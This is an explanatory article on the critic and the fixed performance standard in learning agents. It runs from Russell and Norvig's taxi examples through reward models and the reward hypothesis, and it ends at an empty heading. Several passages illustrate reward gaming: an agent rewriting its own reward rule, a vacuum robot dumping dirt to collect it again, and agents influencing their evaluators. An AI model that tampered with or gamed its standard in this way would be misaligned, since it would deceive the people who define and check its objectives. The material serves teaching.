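# The critic and the external performance standard in learning agents

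## The critic and the performance standard in the textbook learning agent

In artificial intelligence, a learning agent is a program or machine that uses experience to improve its own behavior. To do so, it needs a way to tell good results from bad ones. In the standard textbook design, a component called the critic compares the results of the agent's behavior with a fixed performance standard and sends its assessment to the part of the agent that learns. The standard must stay the same, although learning may change almost everything else about the agent.

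The best-known account of this design is in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. It appears in the chapter *Intelligent Agents* in the third edition (2010), and the fourth edition (2020) keeps most of the wording. The designer is whoever chooses the standard and can revise it from outside. The designer tries to make the standard capture an objective, which is what the people the agent serves want from it, whether or not anyone has written it down. The standard and the objective can differ, and researchers disagree about what to do about that. Some would have the designer get the standard right in advance. Others would have the agent learn it from people before acting on it, or would keep the agent uncertain about it even while acting. Still others doubt that there is a single objective to capture.

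### Basic terms

An agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. The running example in *Intelligent Agents* is an automated taxi. Its sensors include cameras and a speedometer, and its actuators control the steering, accelerator and brake. A percept is the agent's sensor input at a given moment.

A reward is a number indicating how good or bad a situation or action is by the performance standard. A negative reward is a penalty. Programmers usually encode the standard as a reward function, a rule that assigns a reward to each situation or action.

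Expected utility is the average desirability of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If the motorway gives the taxi a trip worth 10 with probability 0.8 and a traffic jam worth 0 with probability 0.2, its expected utility is 8, which is higher than the 7 that a back road is certain to give. The motorway is still the rational choice on a day when the taxi hits the jam. Russell and Norvig make the same point with a pedestrian who rationally decides to cross an empty stretch of the Champs-Élysées to greet a friend and is killed by a cargo door that has fallen off a passing airliner.

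A prior belief is the probability an agent assigns to something before taking in a piece of evidence, and a posterior belief is the probability it assigns afterwards. Suppose the taxi starts with a probability of 0.1 that the road is icy, and that its wheels slip in 90% of hard stops on ice and 10% of hard stops on a clear road. The wheels then slip in a hard stop. The prior probability of ice and a slip together was 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and that of a clear road and a slip together was 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The two explanations are equally likely, so the posterior belief in ice is 0.5.

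Some agents also have a utility function, an internal rule that rates outcomes. Russell and Norvig describe it as an internalization of the external criterion, which they call the "performance measure" when defining rational behavior and the "performance standard" when discussing learning. If the utility function agrees with the external criterion, an agent that maximizes its own utility also does well by that criterion. The two may not agree at first, and an agent that starts with a poor utility function needs information from outside itself to learn a better one.

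### The four components

Some agents never learn at all. The female sphex wasp, for example, has a procedure for choosing actions but nothing that detects when the procedure is failing. She stings a caterpillar, drags it to her burrow, goes inside to check that all is well, and comes out to drag the caterpillar in. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, she drags it back and checks again. Russell and Norvig note that she will keep doing this through dozens of interventions.

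A learning agent has that missing part, along with the means to act on what it registers. The textbook design divides the agent into four components:

- The performance element takes in percepts and chooses actions. In an agent that does not learn, it is the whole agent.
- The critic rates how well the agent is doing by the performance standard.
- The learning element uses the critic's feedback to change the performance element.
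- The problem generator proposes exploratory actions, which may be poor choices in the short run but from which the agent may learn.

Suppose the taxi makes a quick left turn across three lanes of traffic, and its sensors pick up the shocking language of the other drivers. The sound alone doesn't show that the turn was bad. The critic applies the performance standard, which for a taxi would include not disturbing other road users, and sends negative feedback to the learning element. The learning element formulates a rule that such a turn is a bad action and installs the rule in the performance element. The next time the taxi comes to three busy lanes, it responds to a similar percept with a different action, perhaps waiting for a gap.

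The learning element must work out why the other drivers were angry. Their anger does not show whether the fault lay in the speed of the turn, the number of lanes or the lack of a signal, and a rule based on the wrong feature would not improve the taxi's driving. More experience can identify the cause, and the problem generator can speed this up by proposing trials. In the textbook's example, it suggests trying the brakes on different road surfaces. Russell and Norvig compare this to Galileo dropping rocks from a tower in Pisa to arrive at a better theory of motion, not to break the rocks.

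The design of the performance element determines what the learning element can do. Learning means adding or deleting rules if the performance element is a list of rules, and adjusting numbers if it chooses actions by comparing numbers. Russell and Norvig therefore advise designers to ask what kind of performance element the agent will need once it has learned a skill before asking how it will learn that skill.

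### Why there is a standard, and why it is fixed

Russell and Norvig's first reason for the critic is that percepts show what happened but not whether it was a success, so the agent needs a standard to judge them. A chess program can receive a percept showing that it has checkmated its opponent, but nothing in that percept marks checkmate as good. A program meant to let small children win would receive the same percept and should count it as a failure. Similarly, in the left-turn example, swearing counts against the taxi only because of the standard.

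Their second reason is that the agent "must not modify [the standard] to fit its own behavior", so they ask the reader to picture the standard as something outside the agent. Feedback shows the agent where its behavior falls short of the standard so that it can behave better. If the agent could also change the standard, it could remove the shortfall without improving. Earlier in the same chapter, they explain that an agent that measured success by its own opinion of itself could reach perfect rationality by deluding itself, much as people who fail to win a Nobel Prize decide that they never really wanted one. The criterion for success therefore has to rate states of the environment rather than the agent's opinion of its own performance.

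The standard is "outside" the agent in the sense that the agent cannot change it. The book's diagram draws the critic inside the agent and the standard outside it, but in a real taxi the reward function might well be stored in the taxi's own computer, and the rest of the program might hold a complete description of it. The design still works as long as nothing the agent does or learns can rewrite the reward function. Whether engineers can keep a capable machine from gaining access to it is a separate problem. Russell and Norvig suggest that pain and hunger are hard-wired standards in animals, located inside the body. An animal learns where to find food, but it does not have to learn that hunger is bad and cannot easily persuade itself otherwise.

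Calling the standard "fixed" goes slightly further than this argument supports. Russell and Norvig warn about an agent that changes the standard to fit its own behavior. A designer who notices that the taxi is annoying cyclists and adds a penalty for it also changes the standard, but not to make the taxi's behavior look better. The argument therefore rules out changes made by the agent but leaves open whether, and how, people should revise the standard.

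### What an agent can learn without the standard

Much learning doesn't require the performance standard. When the taxi brakes on a wet road, it can observe how quickly it slows down, compare that with what it predicted and correct the prediction. Nobody needs to rate the stop as good or bad. An agent can learn in this way how the world changes by itself and how its own actions affect it. Russell and Norvig observe that this kind of learning does have a standard in a sense, the universal one that predictions should agree with experiment.

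The fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* is more explicit about when a learning agent needs the external standard. It says improving a model of the world is almost always a good idea whatever the standard is, except that a simple, slightly inaccurate model sometimes takes less computation than a perfect one. The agent needs information from the standard to learn a utility function or a reflex rule, which links a percept directly to an action, such as "brake when the car in front shows its brake lights." Observation alone can establish that braking prevents a collision, but learning that the taxi should brake also requires a standard under which collisions are bad.

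The problem generator's work depends only partly on the performance standard. An experiment with the brakes yields a fact about braking that is true under any standard, but the agent needs the standard to judge whether learning that fact was worth the time, the fuel and the passengers' discomfort.

### The taxi and its tips

In Russell and Norvig's account, the performance standard picks out part of the incoming percept as a reward or penalty. The textbook's main example of learning a utility is a taxi that gets no tips from passengers it has thoroughly shaken up. The missing tip is a percept like any other until the standard marks it as a loss, after which the taxi can learn that violent maneuvers reduce its own utility.

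A few invented numbers show how much depends on this. Suppose the taxi can drive smoothly or violently. A smooth trip arrives late and brings a tip of 4. A violent trip arrives early and brings no tip. The taxi keeps one value for each style of driving, an estimate of how much reward that style earns. Both values start at 0, and after each trip the value of the style it used moves halfway toward the reward it received:

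new value = old value + ½ × (reward − old value)

Under one possible standard, the reward is the tip plus 1 point for arriving early, so a smooth trip earns 4 and a violent trip earns 1. Under another, only speed counts, so a smooth trip earns 0 and a violent trip earns 1. After three trips in each style, the values are these:

| Trips in each style | Smooth, tips count | Violent, tips count | Smooth, only speed counts | Violent, only speed counts |
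|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.875 | 0 | 0.875 |

If tips count, the performance element should now choose smooth driving, by 3.5 to 0.875. If only speed counts, it should choose violent driving, by 0.875 to 0. The roads, passengers, trips and learning rule were the same in both cases. Both taxis could also have learned the same accurate model of the world, in which smooth driving brings a tip and violent driving does not. The taxi judged only on speed might predict tips perfectly and still drive violently, because its standard gives tips no weight.

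The example also shows what the problem generator is for. Suppose tips count and the taxi's first trip happens to be violent. The value of violent driving rises to 0.5, while the value of smooth driving stays at 0. A performance element that always picks the action with the higher value will keep driving violently. Its estimate for violent driving will rise toward 1, but it will never try a smooth trip, which would earn 4. If the problem generator suggests a single smooth trip, the value of smooth driving rises to 2, and the taxi drives smoothly from then on.

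If the learning process could rewrite the reward rule as well as the values, it might award 10 points for every violent trip. The value of violent driving would then rise to 5, 7.5 and 8.75 on successive trips. The taxi would be doing well by its own figures, but its passengers would be as shaken as before.

### The other thing called a critic

In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, the word "critic" usually has a different meaning. In an actor-critic method, the actor chooses actions and the critic, a learned value function, predicts how much reward will follow from the present situation. This critic keeps changing as the agent gains experience, whereas the agent is not allowed to change the textbook's performance standard.

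A well-known early example is the pole-balancing system of Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983). The system pushed a cart along a track to keep a pole hinged on top of it upright. Its only feedback was a failure signal when the pole fell past a critical angle or the cart hit the end of the track. This signal could come many pushes after the mistake that caused the failure. The learned value function gave the system a useful evaluation at every moment, based on how likely it was to fail.

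Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, keeps the two meanings apart by dividing the critic into two parts. A fixed critic gives each sensory input a number, its primary reinforcement. In an animal this number stands for a rewarding effect that evolution has wired in. An adaptive critic learns to predict the sum of the primary reinforcement still to come, with later amounts counting for less:

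V = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reinforcement at the next moment, r₂ is the reinforcement at the moment after that, and γ is a discount factor, at least 0 and less than 1. If γ is 0, the agent considers only r₁, and if γ is close to 1, it also gives substantial weight to reinforcement far in the future.

The adaptive critic cannot wait to see all future rewards before correcting itself, so it compares each prediction with the next one. The error is the reward just received, plus the discounted new prediction, minus the old prediction. Barto describes this use of one guess to correct another as "the blind being led by the slightly less blind", because the later guess is usually a little better, since it includes a reward that has actually been received.

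The taxi also illustrates this. Suppose a smooth trip consists of pulling away, rounding a corner and arriving, with a tip of 4 on arrival and no other reward. For simplicity, there is no discount, and each prediction again moves halfway toward its target. On the first trip, the tip raises the prediction made at the corner from 0 to 2. The prediction made at the start stays at 0, because the corner's prediction was still 0 when the taxi got there. On the second trip, the taxi reaches the corner with a prediction of 2 there, so the start's prediction rises to 1. The tip then raises the corner's prediction to 3. On the third trip, the start's prediction rises to 2 and the corner's to 3.5. The tip thus affects predictions made earlier in the trip, and after enough trips these give the taxi an early indication of whether it is doing well.

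If the fixed critic ignores tips, every reward is 0. Every prediction also starts at 0, so every error is 0 and the adaptive critic learns nothing, however many trips the taxi makes. A learned value function spreads the rewards a standard assigns over the moments that lead up to them, and it can do this very well. Barto cites Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, which used an actor-critic design to learn to play at world-class level. But somebody had to specify that the goal was to win. In the textbook's terms, a learned value function is another prediction that the learning element improves, and it differs from a prediction about braking only in that it predicts reward.

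### The same roles in language-model training

A language model is a program that continues text, and its training shows both kinds of learning. In the first stage, developers train the model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. The collection contains the right answers, so nobody has to rate the predictions. This standard is close to the universal standard of agreement with experiment, with written text in place of the physical world.

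In a later stage, developers commonly use reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, something scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The language model is the performance element, and the training algorithm is the learning element. The critic, in the textbook sense, is whatever produces the score. It may be a reward model, a second network trained on judgments by people or another AI of which answers are better. For tasks with checkable results, it may be a verifier, a program that compares a mathematics answer with the known solution or runs tests on code. The problem generator has no single counterpart. Much of the exploration comes from randomness in how the model picks its words, and more comes from the developers' choice of practice problems.

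Many of these systems also include a value model, which predicts the final score of a half-written answer. Engineers often call this network "the critic", but it is a learned value function. If it predicts 0.3 for a half-written proof and the verifier then gives the finished proof a 1, the result is 0.7 higher than predicted, and training makes the steps that led to it more likely.

Developers can leave the value model out. One common method has the language model write several answers to the same problem and compares each answer's score with the group's average. If two out of eight answers are correct, and correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the average is 0.25, so the correct answers are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Training still needs a source of scores, because if every answer received the same score, every difference would be 0 and the model would learn nothing.

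A verifier fits the textbook's picture of a fixed standard quite well, since people define what counts as correct before training starts. A reward model fits less well because it is itself learned. Developers often hold it constant while the language model trains against it, as the textbook design requires, but its scores can be no better than what it learned from the judgments it was trained on.

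## Where the fixed standard came from and what it assumes

Russell and Norvig credit the four-part learning agent to a group of researchers, most of them at Stanford University, who in the late 1970s wanted a common vocabulary for learning programs. Control engineers, pattern recognition specialists and AI researchers were often working on the same problems under different names. *A Model for Learning Systems* (Smith, Mitchell and colleagues, 1977) proposed one framework for all three fields, and *Models of Learning Systems* (Buchanan, Mitchell and colleagues, 1978) described it at greater length in an encyclopedia of computer science.

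### The Stanford model

The framework has six components. The performance element, the critic and the learning element have much the same jobs as in the textbook. An instance selector chooses the examples from which the system learns, a role similar to that of the textbook's problem generator. A blackboard is a shared memory that holds what the system has learned so far and the components' messages to one another. The world model holds all the system's assumptions.

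In the Stanford framework, a learning system's components can change what is on the blackboard, but the system cannot change its own world model. The name can mislead present-day readers, because "world model" now usually means an agent's learned model of how its surroundings behave. For a checkers program, the Stanford world model includes the rules of checkers, the form in which the program stores what it learns, the method it uses to adjust itself, and the standard of performance that the critic applies.

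Buchanan and colleagues describe a designer who runs a learning program on chosen examples, criticizes its behavior, changes its built-in assumptions and tries again. Components inside the program also choose examples, criticize and make changes, so a second program could take over part of the designer's work. Buchanan and colleagues therefore allow for learning systems stacked in layers, in which each layer can change the world model of the layer below. The designer remains above the top layer as the final critic.

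One example is Arthur Samuel's checkers program, developed at IBM. The program rates a board position by adding up features of the board, each multiplied by a weight. In one version, the lower layer learns from positions paired with the moves that experts recommend. When the program ranks the expert's move below another, the critic indicates that the expert's move should come first, and the learning element adjusts the weights accordingly. The upper layer evaluates how well the lower layer learns with its current features, discards useless ones, and picks replacements from a list fixed in advance. The lower layer cannot do this itself because the choice of features is part of its world model. The upper layer also has a fixed world model, which includes the standard it uses to evaluate the lower layer.

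A standard is therefore fixed only in relation to a particular learner. Samuel's upper layer changed only the list of features, and Buchanan and colleagues noted that nobody had yet taken layering as far as their model allowed. But the standard of performance is also part of the world model, so an upper layer could in principle change it too. Training language models with a reward model comes close to this, because one learning process produces the scores that another learns from. A person still decides what the top layer should count as good, however many layers there are.

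Buchanan and colleagues call learning supervised if the environment supplies the correct response to each example, and unsupervised if it does not. (Much of what they call unsupervised would now count as reinforcement learning.) Samuel's program learned without supervision when it played against an opponent, since opponents do not label each move as excellent or terrible. Buchanan and colleagues credit the control theorist Yakov Tsypkin with the related remark that unsupervised learning is "somewhat of an illusion", because a teacher or designer defined at the outset what would count as good performance. That person need not be present while the system runs. This is a persuasive account of where standards come from, but a designer may still set a bad one.

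### The critic's tasks and the sources of its standard

In the Stanford model, the critic always evaluates performance and may have other tasks. Thomas Dietterich and Bruce Buchanan (1981), in *The Role of the Critic in Learning Systems*, gave it three tasks: evaluating performance, assigning credit and blame for the result, and recommending changes. For the taxi that turned left across three lanes, a critic with all three tasks would judge the turn bad, attribute the problem to the number of busy lanes, and recommend waiting for a gap.

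Russell and Norvig's critic only evaluates, and their learning element has to work out the rest, including the diagnosis. Buchanan and colleagues had already conceded that the line between the two components is not sharp. Still, the narrower critic separates evaluation, which needs a standard, from diagnosis, which for a driving agent mostly requires knowledge of how traffic works.

Dietterich and Buchanan also asked where a critic gets its standard, and they found three sources in the programs of their day.

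The standard may come from outside the program, as in Meta-DENDRAL, which learned rules about chemistry. A mass spectrometer breaks molecules into charged fragments and records a peak for each fragment mass it detects. Meta-DENDRAL's performance element used its current rules to predict the peaks for a molecule. Its critic compared the predictions with spectra that chemists had measured, so no programmer had to know the right answers in advance. The critic then classed each rule as acceptable, too specific or too general and recommended adding or deleting conditions.

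A designer can also build the standard into the critic. Donald Waterman's draw poker program could learn either from an expert, who told it what it should have bet, or without one. Without an expert, the critic used the opponent's next action and axioms about poker that Waterman had written to deduce whether the last bet had been acceptable and what a better one would have been. The learning element corrected a mistake by placing a new rule in front of the faulty one.

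A critic can also obtain its standard by searching further than the performance element did. The critic in LEX, a program that learned to solve integrals in calculus, did this. It counted a step as good if the solution path containing it took less than 1.15 times as much computing effort as the best path known. If the best known path takes 100 units of effort, a step on a path taking 110 is good and a step on a path taking 120 is bad. If further search finds a path taking 90, the limit drops from 115 to 103.5, and the step on the 110-unit path becomes bad even though the rule has not changed.

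These standards were in different places. Meta-DENDRAL's came from a laboratory instrument, Waterman's axioms were lines of code, and LEX produced its benchmark with its own search. Buchanan and colleagues describe a clearer case from control engineering, in which a controller learns to make one system behave like another, called the reference model. The critic measures the difference between the two outputs. The reference model can be either an equation, which can count as part of the critic, or a real machine in the environment, and the controller learns in the same way in both cases. As with the taxi's reward function, it matters whether the agent can change the standard, but not where the standard is kept. Even a distant standard fails this test if the agent can send instructions there.

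### How the textbook changed

In the 1995 version of *Intelligent Agents*, from the first edition of their book, Russell and Norvig insist on a performance measure "imposed by some authority" and explain that outside observers decide what success means. Their skeleton of an agent program leaves out the measure because observers apply it from outside. An agent may even do very well without any internal statement of the measure. For example, a calculator's square-root routine gives the right answers although it contains no statement that right answers are the goal.

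According to a footnote, these authorities often get what they ask for rather than what they want. If the owner of a vacuum-cleaning robot measures success by the amount of dirt collected, a clever robot will bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. The owner wants a clean floor, but weighing dirt is easier than determining how clean a floor is.

By the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence* (Russell and Norvig, 2021), a similar example had moved into the main text, and the authority had been replaced by something less definite. Russell and Norvig write that the performance measure is at first in the mind of the machine's designer or in the minds of its users. For most of the book they still assume that somebody can specify it correctly, but they explain why that may fail. People may put the wrong purpose into a machine, and when many users have copies of one program,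 the designer cannot anticipate what each of them prefers.

The larger change, announced in the preface, is to the goal of AI. Earlier editions defined it as building systems that try to maximize expected utility, with human designers supplying the objective. The new edition no longer assumes that the objective is "fixed and known" by the system, which must now act sensibly while uncertain about what people want. Russell has argued at length against the older approach, which he calls the standard model.

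The passage on learning agents nevertheless keeps the fixed performance standard. It is followed shortly by a new example, in which a taxi that does not know people generally dislike loud noises decides to blow its horn continuously so that pedestrians will know it is coming. People cover their ears, swear and possibly cut the wires to the horn. Russell and Norvig say these reactions give the taxi evidence with which to update its utility function.

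At first sight the two passages conflict. A taxi with a fixed standard should already have a rule on whether blowing the horn is bad. If the taxi has to learn this from pedestrians, its standard seems to change as it drives.

The conflict largely disappears if the fixed standard is what people want and the utility function is the taxi's current estimate of it. The pedestrians disliked noise before the taxi arrived, and their dislike does not depend on what the taxi believes, so only the estimate changes. As an invented example, suppose the taxi starts with a probability of 0.2 that people dislike the horn. It believes that a pedestrian who dislikes the horn covers their ears 80% of the time, and that one who does not mind it does so 10% of the time, perhaps because of the cold. When the first pedestrian covers their ears, the weights are 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for dislike and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for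 not minding, so the probability of dislike rises to two-thirds. If a second pedestrian independently does the same, the weights become 0.128 and 0.008, and the probability rises to about 0.94.

The standard could also mark covered ears as a penalty, as the textbook does with missing tips. The taxi would then learn to stop blowing its horn in an ordinary street. But in a street where everyone is carrying heavy shopping in both hands, nobody covers their ears, so a taxi penalized only for covered ears has no reason to keep quiet. A taxi that treats covered ears as evidence can allow for the fact that people with full hands would leave their ears uncovered whether or not they disliked the noise. Since their uncovered ears are almost no evidence either way, the probability of dislike stays near 0.94, and the taxi doesn't blow its horn.

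Russell and Norvig do not state this reconciliation, but their wording supports it. They introduce the horn example with "More generally" right after discussing the missing tips and animals' pain and hunger, as if a tip were a simple case of information about what people prefer.

The drawback of this reconciliation is that, if the standard is what people want, the critic has no copy of it to apply. The critic observes only behavior, so it needs an assumption about how behavior depends on preferences, such as the 80% and 10% in the calculation. If the taxi had those two figures the wrong way round, every covered ear would make it more confident that people enjoy the horn. The designer must therefore supply this assumption or arrange for the taxi to learn it, and in either case checking it requires evidence other than the pedestrians' reactions. In both passages, the standard is outside the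 agent and the agent may not change it, but the passages still differ on whether anything inside the agent can measure how well the agent is doing.

### What the design assumes

The original design, in which a critic applies a known standard, depends on six separate assumptions. A real system may satisfy only some of them.

The first assumption is that the standard exists before learning begins. This turns Tsypkin's point into a requirement, since somebody must decide what counts as good before the critic can judge anything. The requirement is easy to meet in checkers, where the rules determine who has won, but harder to meet for a program that will serve thousands of strangers, some of whom may not have formed a view about the choices it will face. The standard need not be written down. In the version of the poker program that learned from an expert, much of the standard was in the expert's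 head, and the program received it one bet at a time.

The standard must also be correct wherever the agent may go. A standard that rewards a taxi for tips and early arrival might work well in a city where satisfied passengers tip. In a city where nobody tips, the same standard would rate smooth driving at 0 and violent driving at 1, and the taxi would learn to drive violently. A standard can fail this way even if the designer was right about the first city, because learning and exploration take the agent into situations the designer did not have in mind, where the standard still assigns ratings. Textbook examples cannot show how often designers manage to write a good enough standard.

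A fixed standard also assumes that the critic can apply it to what it observes. Russell and Norvig define a performance measure over states of the environment, but a critic inside an agent receives only percepts. The owner of the vacuum-cleaning robot knows exactly what a clean floor is, but the robot's sensors may be unable to distinguish a clean floor from one with dirt under the rug. Designers often substitute something easier to measure. The critic can then evaluate the agent, but the agent learns from the substitute, which may be correct in fewer situations than the original standard.

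A fourth assumption is that the standard does not change while the agent is learning. The Stanford model allows the designer to revise it, but treats each revision as a new version of the system, which the designer then tests again. If the agent is already at work, a revision may not change its behavior right away. For example, the taxi that learned from tips ended with a value of 3.5 for smooth driving and 0.875 for violent driving. If its designer now makes arriving early worth 6 points instead of 1, a violent trip would earn 6 and a smooth one would still earn 4. But the taxi keeps driving smoothly, because 3.5 is more than 0.875, and so never makes the trip that would reveal the change. If the problem generator proposes one violent trip, the value of violent driving rises only to about 3.44. A second violent trip raises it to about 4.72, and the taxi's behavior changes.

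The agent must also have no influence over the standard. The Stanford model partly ensures this by putting the standard in a part of the program that the learning element cannot write to, but the performance element can still influence the critic's judgments through its actions in the world. Waterman's program judged its bets partly by the opponent's next action, which the bets themselves affected. In poker this influence is harmless and is the point of betting. But an agent can influence its evaluation in the same way wherever the critic depends on people or instruments that the agent can affect. A taxi could improve its record by driving well, but it could also do so by persuading passengers to tip after a bad ride, which write-protecting its reward function would not prevent.

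Finally, the learning element treats the critic's evaluations as correct. Most of the AI programs that Buchanan and colleagues surveyed assumed that the information they learned from was error-free. Some learning elements make exactly the change the critic recommends after each example. They learn quickly from a reliable critic, but one bad recommendation may commit them to a mistake they cannot recover from. Others change only a little after each example, or consider several examples together, so they need more examples but are less vulnerable to an occasional error.

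Such caution helps only if the errors tend to cancel out. Suppose a smooth trip is really worth 4, and the critic is equally likely to report 3 or 5. The taxi's value for smooth driving will keep fluctuating but average 4 over many trips. If the critic always reports 5, more trips will only bring the value closer to 5, which is wrong. To correct this error, the agent would need a reason to doubt the critic, such as a passenger's complaint that conflicts with the score. The original design has no place for that doubt, because the standard already determines how much a complaint counts for or against the agent.

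## The case for a fixed standard set by the designer

Advocates of a fixed standard argue that the designer should decide what counts as success and the agent should work out how to achieve it. Tesauro's backgammon program, for example, learned to play at a world-class level without anyone having to tell it how. A fixed standard also makes mistakes easier to trace. If a taxi endangers cyclists because its standard leaves them out, people can read the standard, find the omission and correct it. That is much harder if the taxi has learned its own standard of good driving, stored across millions of numbers.

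A fixed standard only helps if designers can put their goals into a form that a learning algorithm can use. In reinforcement learning, that form is a reward function, so the case for a fixed standard starts with the claim that reward functions can express those goals.

### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which states that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single number, the reward, that the agent receives over time. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) specifies exactly which goals fit this description.

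They represent a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. Since an agent can rarely be sure what will happen, the preferences also cover gambles, such as a 90% chance of one history and a 10% chance of another. They then ask when a reward function can rank behaviors in the same order as the preferences do, using only the agent's latest observation and action to set each reward. They proved that it can if and only if the preferences satisfy five conditions:

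- Completeness: given any two gambles, the designer either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: a designer who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: a designer who prefers a smooth trip to a violent one also prefers a coin toss between a smooth trip and a canceled trip to a coin toss between a violent trip and a canceled trip.
- Continuity: if a smooth trip is better than a violent one and a violent one is better than a crash, then some gamble between a smooth trip and a crash is exactly as good as the violent trip.
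- Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, and this factor depends only on the added step.

Completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity come from the utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Together they are enough to give every history a utility. A designer could then define the reward for each step as the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far. The trouble is that such a reward may depend on everything that has happened since the agent started. Temporal γ-indifference removes this dependence. If t is a first step and h is the history that follows it, the utility u of the whole becomes

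u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t) is its discount factor. Suppose a smooth trip is worth 4 and a violent trip 1, and that waiting at a taxi rank has a reward of −1 and a discount factor of 0.9. Waiting and then driving smoothly is worth −1 + 0.9 × 4 = 2.6, and waiting and then driving violently is worth −1 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.1. The difference between the two trips has shrunk from 3 to 2.7, and the wait would shrink the difference between any other two trips by the same 10%.

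The theorem also covers a designer who sets the goal for a separate agent. In that version, the preferences are over what the designer observes, which may be more than the agent observes. A taxi company that reads its passengers' complaints can therefore turn its preferences about complaints into rewards, even if the taxi never sees a complaint.

Some ordinary goals don't meet the conditions. Suppose a designer wants the taxi to earn as much as possible while causing at most 1 complaint a day on average. Plan A earns 60 with 1 complaint, and plan B earns 80 with 2. The designer prefers A because B breaks the limit. Plan C earns 50 with no complaints. If the taxi tosses a coin each morning to choose between B and C, it averages 65 with 1 complaint, which is within the limit. A toss between A and C averages 55 with half a complaint. The designer prefers the toss that includes B, despite preferring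 A to B, and this violates independence.

A reward function could instead subtract 25 for each complaint. A is then worth 35, B 30 and C 50, so A beats B both alone and in the coin toss. But a penalty is a different goal from a limit, and Bowling and colleagues accept that goals with limits of this kind can fall outside their theorem. A defender of the hypothesis can reply that a designer who rejects plan B outright but accepts it on a coin toss has not decided how bad a complaint is. That reply seems fair for complaints, but it is less convincing for a legal limit, which the company may have to respect without having any view on how bad a violation is.

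### A task that needs memory

Most reinforcement learning uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) looked for tasks that such rewards cannot express. They imagined a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and can convey it to a learning agent, Bob, only by choosing a reward function.

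Their simplest revealing example has two states and two actions, and the agent must use each action in exactly one state. For instance, a taxi might drive from the station to the airport and back, taking either the coast road or the motorway each way. The designer wants it to use both roads on every round trip, in either order. The taxi's state is only its location, so the reward for each leg can depend on the direction and the road, but not on the road it took on the previous leg.

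Taking the coast road out and the motorway back must earn more than taking the coast road both ways. The outward leg is the same in both cases, so the motorway must earn more than the coast road on the way back. But taking the motorway out and the coast road back must also earn more than taking the motorway both ways, so the coast road must earn more than the motorway on the way back. No pair of numbers can satisfy both requirements.

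Abel and colleagues give another, more familiar case, in which an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, but any of the four will do. They also tested random sets of acceptable behaviors in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, using 200 sets at each setting. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could not express some of the sets. The failures therefore extend beyond a few contrived examples, although people rarely want a random set of behaviors.

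The taxi's designer can easily fix this by having the state also record which road the taxi took to the airport, then giving a reward of 1 for returning by the other one. Bowling and colleagues make this reply, citing later work by Abel and others on building such states. In their terms, the original task violates temporal γ-indifference. The preference between the coast road and the motorway for the return reverses depending on which one the taxi took out. A factor between 0 and 1 can weaken a preference but never reverse it, so no factor fits both cases.

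A designer's attitude to risk can create the same need for memory. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between 0 and 1. If its designer dislikes variation enough, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. It can do so only if its state includes the number it received. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives exact conditions under which Markov rewards can express risk-sensitive goals and several other kinds of task.

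Adding memory multiplies the number of cases an agent must distinguish. A taxi that must remember which of two roads it took on each of 20 legs has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible records, and it will see almost none of them twice. The designer therefore has to know which facts about the past matter and record only those.

Abel and colleagues give designers algorithms that take a description of an environment and a task, and either construct a Markov reward function that expresses the task or report that none exists. One way to describe the task is to list all the acceptable behaviors, but a designer who can do that already knows how the agent should act, and so loses the main advantage of specifying only what counts as success. Abel and colleagues also proved that a task can be expressible in each of two environments even when no single reward function expresses it in both. Alice may therefore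 need to know where Bob will work before she can write his reward.

The reward hypothesis largely survives the counterexamples as a claim about what is possible. For any goal that meets the four conditions of utility theory, a suitable reward exists if the state records enough information. This helps little if the designer does not know what to record. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists the hypothesis as one of three assumptions that have shaped the field.

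### Whether reward is enough

Even if a designer can express a goal as reward, an agent may need many different abilities to achieve it. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose in *Reward is enough* that maximizing reward in a rich environment is enough to produce most, if not all, of the abilities that researchers study in natural and artificial intelligence. On this view, the designer does not need to give the agent a separate goal for each ability, such as parsing sentences for language. A squirrel that tries to get as much food as possible has to recognize nuts, remember where it buried them and cope with rivals. Similarly, a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness would have to learn to see, handle dishes and deal with the people who use the kitchen.

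If they are right, a designer can concentrate on one standard and leave the abilities to learning. In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) replies that reward maximization cannot explain much of what intelligent beings do, including learning language and imitating others. He traces the idea to behaviorism and to economists' picture of people as maximizers of gain. This dispute is about where abilities come from, and settling it would not show whether a designer has chosen the right reward. With the wrong reward, the kitchen robot could use its social skills to persuade everyone to eat out so that the kitchen stays clean.

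### Letting users adjust the reward

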